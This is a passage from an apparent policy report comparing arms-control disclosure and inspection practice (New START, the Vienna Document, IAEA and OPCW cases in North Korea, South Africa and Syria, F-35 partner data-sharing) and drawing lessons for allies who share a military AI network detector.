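Russia did roughly that with the Avangard, a glide vehicle that separates from its missile and manoeuvres towards the target at very high speed. Vladimir Putin presented it publicly in March 2018, and the Kremlin announced that it had entered serial production that year. *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States* (Dahlgren, 2019) notes that the Avangard fits on the SS-19, a Soviet-designed missile that the treaty already covered.

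For a time it was unclear how New START applied to the new weapons Putin had announced, and the Trump administration criticised the treaty for leaving them out. In November 2019 a Russian Foreign Ministry official, Vladimir Leontyev, indicated that two of them, the Avangard and the large Sarmat missile, could come under the treaty without serious problems. *Moscow Sends Warning on New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2019) describes this as the first time Russia had said so. Leontyev excluded the Kinzhal air-launched missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Including those three would have required an amendment, and Russia would have wanted to discuss American weapons in return. The treaty allowed either side to raise a new kind of weapon for discussion but did not require the other side to show it.

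Russia showed the Avangard to an American inspection team on Russian territory from 24 to 26 November 2019. The Russian Defence Ministry said the weapon would go on combat duty in December, according to Air Force Times' *Russia shows hypersonic weapon to US inspectors* (2019), and on 27 December Russia announced that the first regiment had done so. The inspectors therefore saw the weapon about a month before it formally entered service. They may have seen it after the first installation, however, because The War Zone's *U.S. Inspectors Have Examined Russia’s Imminently Operational Hypersonic Missile* (2019) cites earlier reports that Russia had already placed the first two in silos in November. The disclosure also came some 20 months after Putin's speech, too late to influence whether Russia built the weapon.

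TASS's *Russia demonstrates Avangard hypersonic missile system to US* (2019) quotes the ministry as saying that it had acted under the treaty to keep it "viable and effective". Russia also had a political reason to be open. New START was due to expire in February 2021, and Moscow wanted to extend it, but Washington had not decided whether to do so. On 27 November, the day after the showing ended, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had proposed a five-year extension. The showing answered part of the American complaint while Russia was seeking an extension, so it is weak evidence that a duty to exhibit weapons works when a state would rather not comply.

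Neither government published what the inspectors recorded. Such an exhibition lets inspectors see and measure a missile so that they can recognise it later at a base. It cannot show whether the glider flies at 27 times the speed of sound, as the Russian military said, or how its flight path is determined. Those gaps did not matter much for the treaty's purpose, which was to count weapons.

### Afterwards: the Vienna Document

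The Vienna Document applies to conventional forces in Europe and Central Asia. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including the United States and Russia, agreed the current version in 2011. The first state to deploy a new type of tank, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopter or similar equipment in the region must demonstrate it to all the others "at the earliest opportunity", and no later than a year after deployment begins.

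A state that later buys the same tank does not have to repeat the demonstration, so the rule lets a large audience learn about each model together with little effort. A separate provision requires states to share technical data on a new type no later than when one of them first deploys it in the region. This gives the others some information during the year allowed for the demonstration. States also exchange photographs, which help officers recognise the equipment.

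A year's delay in disclosing a new tank is tolerable because its gun and armour will be much the same when foreign visitors see it, and an army takes years to replace its tanks. The delay also lets the owner finish training its crews and gives rivals less time to prepare before the tank enters service. However, other states have no chance to question the design before soldiers depend on it.

### How New START's disclosure stopped

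Inspections were the first New START measure to stop. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of COVID-19, while data exchanges and notifications continued. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but inspections never resumed. Russia formally barred them in August 2022, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for its own inspectors to visit the United States. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had breached the treaty by refusing inspections and a meeting of its commission.

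The following month Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and arms control talks included France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. Between March and June 2023, the United States responded by withholding its own lists, most notifications and telemetry, and by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia complied again.

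Russia promised to stay within New START's numerical limits, and both governments said they would continue to give launch notices under the 1988 agreement, which was separate from New START and had no end date.

The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, viewed what remained as in effect a good-faith commitment to the limits. In its report on 2024, the US State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. With inspections and current lists, the department could have tested that suspicion at particular bases.

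New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits for another year, and Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the Kremlin doubted that the treaty's provisions could be extended informally.

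Six days after New START expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Without disclosure, Russia has limited means of checking whether the United States is doing so. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so they would miss warheads being added to existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, warned the Senate that Russia could add them faster than the United States could.

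On the day the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to re-establish a high-level military dialogue, according to AFP's *US, Russia agree to reestablish high-level military-to-military dialogue* (2026). The same day, in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, a Russian military analyst urged both sides to keep exchanging launch notices, which suggests he did not assume the practice would continue.

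On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not require them to exchange data, admit inspectors or exhibit new weapons. It also does not mention AI, although before the meeting The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

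Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the text would not force countries to comply. According to RT, Ryabkov said the next day that there was no basis yet for early disarmament talks. Liang (2026), in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, sees one possible opening, because Xi's opening statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The Arms Control Today editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

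### Software that changes after partners have seen it

The Avangard that inspectors saw in November was, as far as anyone knows, the same weapon that entered service in December. By contrast, suppose state A in the invented alliance updates its network detector every two weeks. If A announced a new version and exhibited it 30 days later, as START I allowed, it would have issued two more updates by then. Under the Vienna Document's one-year limit, it could have issued 26. An exhibition would still be useful if A showed the exact version it was about to launch and gave its partners a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the files. B could recompute the code in October to check whether the files had changed, but this wouldn't show whether the change mattered.

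Code 3.1 deals with changes better than any of the weapons rules, because engineers also alter nuclear plants after inspectors have seen them. Under the IAEA template, a state reports a proposed significant change as soon as it decides to make it, and sends the as-built details once the work is complete. The state can report other changes in its next routine accounting report. The agency and the state agree in advance on a list of changes that count as significant for each plant.

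Under a draft regulation from the UK government (2026), an operator would have to send preliminary design information again, as it would for a new plant, if an alteration changes the plant's purpose or type, the category of its nuclear material, its design capacity or its maximum inventory. The requirement depends on what the plant can do after the alteration, regardless of the amount of construction work.

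A, B and C could write a similar list for the detector. They might treat it as a new system if A let it cut connections without asking an operator, or extended it to a new kind of network. Retraining it on different data, or a change in its false-alarm rate beyond an agreed margin, would count as a significant change. A would have to announce such a change when it decided to make it, and describe it again after testing. A could report corrections to the display in a monthly summary. Such a list would have covered A's July update if the update changed how the detector performed.

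Any rule that requires advance notice is hard to apply to security patches. If A discovers that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it may decide on a repair and install it the same day, before it can safely tell anyone. New START's five-day limit for reporting changes would suit this case better. The IAEA template also has a 72-hour deadline for reporting certain losses of nuclear material, which could be a model for reporting serious failures of the detector.

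A deadline also needs a starting point that other parties can observe. New START used events such as a bomber leaving its assembly hall. The closest equivalent for shared software is its first connection to a partner's network, which the partner can record. Rivals usually have no such event to observe, and a rule based on the decision to develop a program would depend entirely on each state's account of its own decisions. Iran and the IAEA disagreed about when Iran should have disclosed its Fordow enrichment plant, even though that was a physical construction site inside a mountain.

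Rivals could adopt launch notices with fewer changes, but only for activities that the other side can detect. A state that plans a large test of automated network defences might warn others a day ahead if the test will send unusual traffic across their networks. The recipients would learn that the traffic is not an attack, but they would learn almost nothing about the software. The warning would have to reach the people who watch the network as well as the foreign ministry, as the Norwegian rocket incident showed.

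The Vienna Document requires a demonstration only from the first user. It would be a mistake to rely on this rule for commercial software, even though many armies may buy the same product. A tank performs much the same for its second owner as for its first, but A's detector performed differently, so each later user would still need test results from its own networks.

Allies do not need a complete system at the outset. They could begin with notices of new versions and add test data later. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The fate of New START is a reason to put the simplest notices in a separate agreement, as the two governments did in 1988, so that a dispute over inspections does not end the notices too.

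## How inspectors have handled incomplete declarations

Inspectors who suspect that a declaration is incomplete have to establish that something is missing and find out what it is. The second task usually takes far more help from the state. North Korea, South Africa and Syria each left something important out of what they told inspectors, and the amount of help they later gave varied widely.

### Checking a first inventory

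A state's first declaration is the hardest to check, because inspectors have nothing earlier to compare it with. Once they have accepted an opening stock, they only need to account for changes. To check the opening stock itself, they have to reconstruct the past:

expected stock = everything produced − everything used, exported or lost

The state holds all the relevant records. IAEA inspectors begin with ad hoc inspections, which let them examine the declared material before the agency and the state have established a routine.

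Samples give inspectors evidence that does not depend on the state's records. In environmental sampling, which the IAEA adopted in the mid-1990s, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The particles can show how far someone has enriched uranium, and they are very hard to clean out of a building. Chemical weapons inspectors test samples for toxic agents and their breakdown products. A trace shows that someone handled a material at a site, but rarely how much of it.

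### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, more than six years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May, declaring a small amount of plutonium and saying it had separated all of it from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea's foreign minister promised in May 1992 that the agency could see anything it liked, including sites North Korea had not listed.

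By July the samples contradicted this account. The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste.

Chemistry can also date such an operation. Plutonium from a reactor contains plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 about every 14.3 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. If r is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation is

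t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + r) years

A single operation should give a single date, so ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 would indicate separate operations about one, two and three years earlier. Published accounts of the agency's analysis date North Korea's separation work to 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. IAEA officials told North Korea that there might be undeclared "grams or kilograms". The difference matters because the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. The waste from the earlier operations could have narrowed the range. American satellite pictures showed two undeclared structures of the type that normally holds such waste, and North Korea had tried to disguise the structures by planting trees, according to a UN account.

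North Korea allowed IAEA officials to visit two sites briefly in September 1992. One had no connection with nuclear work. At the other, the officials saw only the visible storey of a building under military control, and later information indicated that it had another level underground. When the agency asked to return and take samples, North Korea objected that the site was military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The IAEA replied that military status did not exempt a site from inspection, and that its own samples had first raised the doubts.

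On 9 February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, meaning one outside the routine schedule or at places routine inspections do not cover. The agreement allowed one whenever the state's information was inadequate, but the state had to consent to access to additional places. If it refused, the agency's board could declare access essential and urgent but could not force entry.

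The board did so on 25 February and gave North Korea a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. A week later Blix offered to discuss arrangements to ease its security concerns, provided that inspectors could still take samples. North Korea did not accept, and on 1 April, almost eleven months after the initial report, the board found it in non-compliance.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, and then disputed which duties still applied (WISE International describes the legal argument). According to a UN document, its atomic energy minister told Blix in September not to insist on "inspection only" and called the matter a political issue. In a statement that the UN (1994) circulated the following year, North Korea claimed a "unique status" under the treaty. It would accept inspections only to confirm that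 it had diverted nothing since February 1993, which excluded the period in dispute.

The fuel still inside the reactor was the last good source of evidence. Inspectors wanted to set aside selected rods and record their positions, because the wear on each rod would have shown whether the core was the original or a replacement. In mid-1994 North Korea unloaded the rods without allowing this, and the way it removed them made the tests impossible, as NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)* recounts.

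An October 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor and postponed the full check of the initial report until builders had made substantial progress on two new power reactors. The agreement collapsed after 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them before the country's safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991. South Africa's initial report, the following month, listed its highly enriched uranium but did not mention that much of it had come from bombs. The report had to cover existing material, but the agreement did not clearly require South Africa to disclose how it had used that material.

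Other governments had long suspected South Africa of having a weapons programme, and its pilot enrichment plant had run for years without inspections. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. South Africa offered access anywhere and at any time, within reason, which went well beyond its obligations. It also opened the historical operating and accounting records of its enrichment plants.

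The main check was whether the amount of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb, entering a plant equaled the amount leaving as product and waste. If a hypothetical plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 0.711% uranium-235, it receives 711 kilograms of the isotope. If it discards 99 tonnes of waste at 0.50%, the waste holds 495 kilograms and the product must hold 216. But if the waste actually averaged 0.48%, the product would hold about 236. A measurement error of 0.02 percentage points would hide about 20 kilograms or show 20 that did not exist. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

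The real balance showed apparent discrepancies in 1992, although the inspectors found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. They used the operating records to assess how the plant had performed in each period and how much it could have made.

De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. The agency then added weapons specialists to its team, which interviewed staff, visited the former weapons buildings and compared the dismantling records with the stored uranium. The team also watched workers disable two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. The government had destroyed the bomb designs and many technical papers before the announcement, but the records of the material survived. In September 1993, just under two years after the initial report, the agency concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, within the unavoidable uncertainty.

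### Syria under Assad, 2013 to 2024

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It had earlier told a UN committee that it had no chemical weapons. The convention gives a new member 30 days to declare its weapons and production facilities to the treaty's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria declared 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries destroyed the chemicals after they were removed from Syria in 2014, and inspectors confirmed that the facilities had been destroyed.

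As Al-Bab (2025) points out, the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared. Some people on social media took this as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons left. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check whether the declaration was complete. The team raised 26 issues over the years and resolved seven. By October 2024 Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, according to the human rights group SNHR. An amendment may correct an honest mistake, but a state can also use amendments to admit only what inspectors have already discovered. In 2016 the OPCW's head complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible".

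Investigators attributed nine later uses of chemical weapons to Syria's armed forces. Arias (2024), in *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias*, inferred from this that Syria must have possessed the weapons it used.

Inspectors had stronger formal rights in Syria than North Korea had ever accepted. A UN Security Council resolution and an OPCW decision entitled them to immediate and unfettered access to any place in the country. But Arias said the government refused entry to the team that identified attackers and to one of the leading experts on the declaration. The OPCW cut its presence and spending there by more than 80% between 2018 and 2023.

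In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended its voting and other rights. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 with 19 issues still open.

### Syria since the government fell

The new authorities let inspectors in, and visits to suspected sites began in March 2025. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have had some role in the programme. By late May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They judged that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of the sites they visited.

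The work is slow even when the host country cooperates. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and the laboratory found a chemical warfare agent. They took more samples in January 2026 and found a second agent. They gave Syria the summary of those results in May 2026, nine months after the first samples.

Syria reported finding 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but they were gone when inspectors arrived in January 2026. A team later saw what may have been pieces of them in a scrapyard, according to the UN's account of a Security Council meeting, *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme*. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW team leader, told the meeting that the new government had no institutional knowledge of the programme, and that ruins, mines and booby traps made the sites dangerous. Israel had bombed some of the sites after Assad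 fell. The war against Iran then forced inspectors out of Syria from mid-March until the spring.

In May 2026, a team found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the UN summary of her briefing.

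Syria amended its declaration that month. Nakamitsu said in September that it had added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions from Syria destroyed under OPCW verification since 2014. In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency report *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

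The discoveries support the inspectors' long-held view that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They do not yet show how much chemical agent Assad's government kept, since the munitions Syria declared in June were empty. Russia still says the OPCW prolonged the dispute for political reasons. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bombs found at sites Syria had never declared, although Russia has also demanded that the finds be examined more closely.

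In July 2026 the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights. Members had required Syria to complete everything the council demanded in 2020 first, but in November 2025 they allowed the council to consider progress instead. This rewarded a new government for cooperating on a problem it had inherited. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect Syria ever to have a fully accurate declaration.

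The gaps may extend beyond chemical weapons. According to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the IAEA has found that Assad's government also failed to report nuclear material.

### From special inspections to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA has sought a special inspection only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one after learning that its communist predecessor had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. North Korea refused the other. The agency rarely asks for special inspections because asking implies that it no longer believes the state.

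Iraq had meanwhile come close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which, Baker notes, drove governments to strengthen the system. The main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. It works in two ways:

- States declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site.
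- Inspectors can visit places outside the routine, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can take environmental samples there.

Baker writes that the agency decides where to look using its own analysis and voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, then investigates the suspect site. It does this far more often under the protocol because requesting access is less politically difficult. The agency makes dozens of such visits every year, so a request does not have to imply that the state has lied.

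### Managed access, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention's most detailed rules on managed access are for challenge inspections. Any member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not.

1. The requesting state names the site and explains its suspicion. The executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes three-quarters of all its members.
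2. The OPCW gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country.
3. The host may propose a different boundary around the site, and the two sides negotiate. Meanwhile, the host must record vehicles leaving the site, so that nobody can drive evidence away unnoticed.
4. The host must let the team inside the boundary within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
5. The host may remove secret papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned substances are present.
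6. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.
7. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The team's report must describe how well the host cooperated.

The host may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If a site has 40 buildings and inspectors may enter any ten, they have a 25% chance of entering the one that hides a violation. If the violation needs three buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them is

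1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%

The host keeps 30 buildings private and still runs a serious risk of detection. In the invented alliance, B could likewise choose ten of A's 40 secret test runs and see only those results. But A would have to commit to the list of runs before B chooses, or it could leave out the embarrassing ones.

Under the IAEA's simpler version, a state can say in advance which places on a site may need managed access, so the two sides can settle the arrangements before a dispute begins.

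### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The approval procedure does not explain this, because a requested inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

The risk of finding nothing is one deterrent to requesting an inspection. A host could have five days or more between the first notice and the team's entry, enough time to move a small stock if it can get the stock past the exit checks. An inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help clear the accused. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused could retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser.

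The reason was simpler in Syria, where another request would have added little because the Security Council had already given inspectors a right of access at least as broad and the government obstructed them anyway.

The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but that effect cannot be observed. The longer these inspections go unused, the more dramatic the first request becomes. An agreement on military AI would do better with a few routine visits each year, so that asking to see a test record does not amount to an accusation.

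### Who may read a declaration

A state will declare more if it trusts the recipient to protect the information. When a British MP asked about North Korea's reactors in May 1992, the minister could offer only a press release and a briefing transcript. The IAEA held further details in confidence, according to Hansard (1992).

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The declaring state marks information as restricted, protected or highly protected, and OPCW staff may see it only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave. The OPCW's head must investigate suspected leaks, and a special commission can handle disputes between states.

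OPCW members are entitled to see the confidential declarations they need to judge whether another state is complying, but the OPCW cannot publish those declarations without permission, except in general terms. Its public reports on Syria therefore give the number of open issues and describe them broadly, without reproducing the declaration.

This is a better model than the security exception in the voluntary texts on military AI, because a state that marks a document as secret can limit who reads it but must still hand it over. Under such rules, A could give its full report on stolen passwords to named experts in B and C, though the report could still leak.

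### What allowed inspectors to resolve the gaps

| | North Korea | South Africa | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | Plutonium from one operation | Its uranium, without the weapons history | 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals |
| **Cause of doubt** | Samples and satellite pictures | Old suspicions and an uncertain uranium balance | Implausible answers, samples and later attacks |
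| **Access sought** | Two suspected waste sites | Plants, records and former weapons sites | Any place in the country |
| **Access allowed** | One partial visit, then refusal | Almost everything requested | Limited until 2024, broad since |
| **Time** | 11 months to a finding of non-compliance | Just under two years | 13 years so far |
| **Outcome** | Never resolved | Resolved, with some uncertainty | New weapons declared and search continuing |

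Inspectors could detect a gap in a declaration without the state's goodwill. In North Korea they needed only about two months and samples of material the government had presented. To hide the gap, North Korea had to invent a history consistent with both the plutonium and the waste, which it failed to do.

To measure the gap between what a state had declared and what it had done, inspectors needed records from the time, people who could explain them, and access to the sites where the work was done. South Africa provided all three. Syria's new government provides access, but its records are incomplete, and many of the people who ran the programme have reason to stay silent.

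South Africa is poor evidence that inspectors can force a government to reveal a secret. It had already chosen to disarm, and de Klerk announced the programme on his own timetable. The country had no bombs left to protect and wanted other countries to believe that, so its openness may not show much about how inspections work when a government wants to keep what it is hiding.

South Africa's decision to disarm was not enough to show that its declarations were complete. It had already dismantled its bombs when its safeguards agreement took effect, but it hid that they had existed for another 18 months. Once it admitted this, other states had only its word that there had been six bombs and not eight, and the plant records allowed the IAEA to test that claim. Willingness has not been enough in Syria either, where the government since 2024 has wanted inspectors to succeed but cannot give them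 comparable records.

Delay made concealment easier in North Korea and Syria, whether or not anyone intended it. North Korea unloaded the fuel rods, and someone apparently cut up the Syrian cylinders for scrap. A duty to preserve evidence is therefore worth having from the first day, even if the parties cannot yet agree on who may examine it.

For a shared AI system, the nearest equivalent to a plutonium sample is a partner's own test. Suppose A declares that its detector catches 90% of intrusions, and B stages 100 attacks on its own network and sees only 40 alarms. B then knows that the figure doesn't hold on its network, but not whether A lied, tested badly or tested on different traffic. Dated test records and the exact version A tested could settle the question if A had been required to keep them, a requirement that matters because a log is much easier to delete than a reactor is to unload.

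### The concealment nobody has found

These three cases are known because something came to light. A state that hid a programme successfully would appear in the record as one that complied. The known cases would look the same whether inspectors had exposed all three concealments that occurred or only three out of six, so they can't be used to estimate how often inspectors detect concealment.

Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, and inspectors spent years overseeing their destruction. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared mustard gas shells that he had hidden. Romania's plutonium and Syria's bombs also came to light after a change of government. Governments still in power may have similar secrets.

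An unresolved declaration is not proof of a hidden stock either, as governments learned in Iraq.

Case histories can show how inspectors uncover a gap, but not how likely they are to detect one, and deterrence depends on that likelihood. Exercises can help estimate it, because the organisers know what they have hidden. The OPCW already practises challenge inspections this way. Allies sharing a detector could plant faults in a test copy and count how many their checkers find. However, a state determined to deceive would probably hide its faults more carefully than the organisers of an exercise.

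## What partners learn about shared military systems

Allies who share a weapon want one another to use it well, so they have less reason to deceive each other than governments had to deceive nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors. But the country that develops the weapon knows far more about it than the countries that buy it. The best-documented example is the F-35, a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, delivers the jet's software in stages.

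### Three levels of partner

Countries that paid more to join the F-35 programme got more influence over it. Pete Aldridge, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described three levels of partnership in a briefing reported by DVIDS, the US military's media service. Britain, at the first level, contributed $2 billion, took part in choosing the design and had staff in the programme office. Italy and the Netherlands, at the second level, were to contribute between $800 million and $1 billion each. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined at the third level for smaller sums.

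In 2006 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that officials were deciding case by case whether to release classified technology to partners. Partners that joined early had therefore committed money before they knew what the United States would tell them.

### Britain and the source code

An air force can fly a jet without its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, but needs that code to change the jet's software independently. Britain wanted to be able to maintain and adapt its own F-35s. It was the most vocal of the partners that feared the United States would withhold the stealth and avionics technology needed to do so, according to Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006).

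The dispute reached the president and the prime minister, who resolved it in 2006. That December Britain signed the agreement on producing and further developing the jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the United States reopened the question in late 2009, when a programme official said that no partner would receive the code.

Source code would have given Britain more freedom to modify the jet, but Britain would still have needed test results to know how well the jet performed in combat conditions.

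### A share in the testing

In July 2014, Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States agreed to test the F-35 together. The agreement, published in the US Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014), capped the shared cost at about $551 million, of which the United States would pay 82%, Britain 8%, the Netherlands 7% and Australia 3%.

Britain, the Netherlands and Australia all placed staff in the test team. The United States had two votes on the committee that oversaw the team, and Britain had one. The Dutch and Australian delegates had no general vote, though they helped approve financial procedures and job descriptions. If the committee could not decide in time, the American test director carried on in the meantime.

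The agreement covers several kinds of disclosure:

- **Test results:** The United States would give its partners a test report to help them decide whether to buy and use the jet. They could also write their own.
- **Data:** Governments would share the information their staff produced during the tests, free of charge. A government that already held other relevant information would decide, after consulting the partner that asked for it, whether the project needed it.
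- **Safety:** Governments would notify one another "as soon as possible" of events that had made the jet unsafe or might do so.
- **Extra tests:** A partner could test how the jet worked with its own systems, at its own expense, if the director approved and the main tests did not suffer.

National disclosure rules limit most of these promises by determining what goes into the report and which test activities a partner's staff may join. In the invented alliance, a similar agreement would have entitled B to A's March test report, but A could still have blacked out the pages on stolen passwords. B's officers in the test team might at least have known that those tests had taken place.

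The agreement is stricter when a government limits which contractors may receive its export-controlled information. That government must promptly tell the others, and if one objects, they must immediately discuss how to resolve the problem or reduce the harm. The voluntary texts on military AI have no comparable procedure for questioning a restriction.

### Maintenance data flowing back

The F-35's logistics system manages spare parts, maintenance and warnings of likely failures. Squadron computers connect to a national hub, which connects through a central unit to Lockheed Martin's worldwide support system, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the 2024 annual report of the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E).

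Anyone with all of a country's maintenance records could estimate how many jets it was able to fly on a given day. Norway was among the partners that wanted a filter to hold back sensitive data. In this case the developer may learn more about a partner's forces than the partner intended to reveal.

Partners also need to know what would happen if the connection failed. In 2023 and 2024, testers disconnected parts of the system to see how this affected flight operations. The testing office called the test limited, and its public report does not include the results.

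An AI system that helps choose targets could send back much more sensitive data than a maintenance system, including what its users were looking for and which suggestions they rejected.

### Public and restricted test reports

The testing office, DOT&E, publishes an annual report on major weapons. In early 2022 it issued a public version and a fuller one restricted to Defense Department personnel and congressional staff. The stated readership of the fuller version did not include allied governments, although they may have received the information another way.

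POGO, an American watchdog group, complained in *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021* that the meaningful details appeared only in the restricted version. Breaking Defense obtained the restricted F-35 section and found little in it that would surprise people who followed the programme closely. If so, the restriction protected very little. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the office abandoned the two-version system a year later, after members of Congress complained.

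The office's full assessment of the F-35's combat trials, completed in February 2024, was classified. The office's next annual report left out the findings on how effective the jet was in combat. POGO obtained a redacted copy of the assessment under freedom of information law. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) described the assessment's findings that November, including inaccurate guns and unresolved concerns about cyber defences.

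Public documents do not show how much of the classified assessment the three allied governments received, or when. People in those countries learned about many of the jet's faults from American auditors, journalists and campaigners. If a shared system were developed in a country with weaker domestic oversight, voters in partner countries might learn far less.

### Nearly a thousand jets before approval

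Operational testing puts production aircraft through realistic missions to find out whether they are fit for combat. The F-35's formal trials began in 2018 and ended in September 2023 with 64 simulated missions. By the end of that month, Lockheed Martin had already built 628 jets for US forces, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2023.

The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024 after considering the test report, according to the US Department of Defense's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production* (2024). By then the programme had delivered more than 990 jets to American and foreign customers, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last* reported. The decision came more than four years late.

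Partners therefore relied on the F-35 for years before the process meant to establish its readiness was finished. The testers could still recommend repairs, but their final report came too late to influence most decisions to buy those first 990 jets. An agreement that delayed disclosure of test results until "full launch" could have the same weakness if the developer kept saying that a widely used system was in early access.

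### Newer jets with fewer working functions

In July 2023 US forces stopped accepting new F-35s because the software did not work properly on upgraded computers called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). A year later they agreed to take the jets with a version of the software that lacked some combat functions already available on older F-35s. The testing office reported that the extent of the limitations was unknown.

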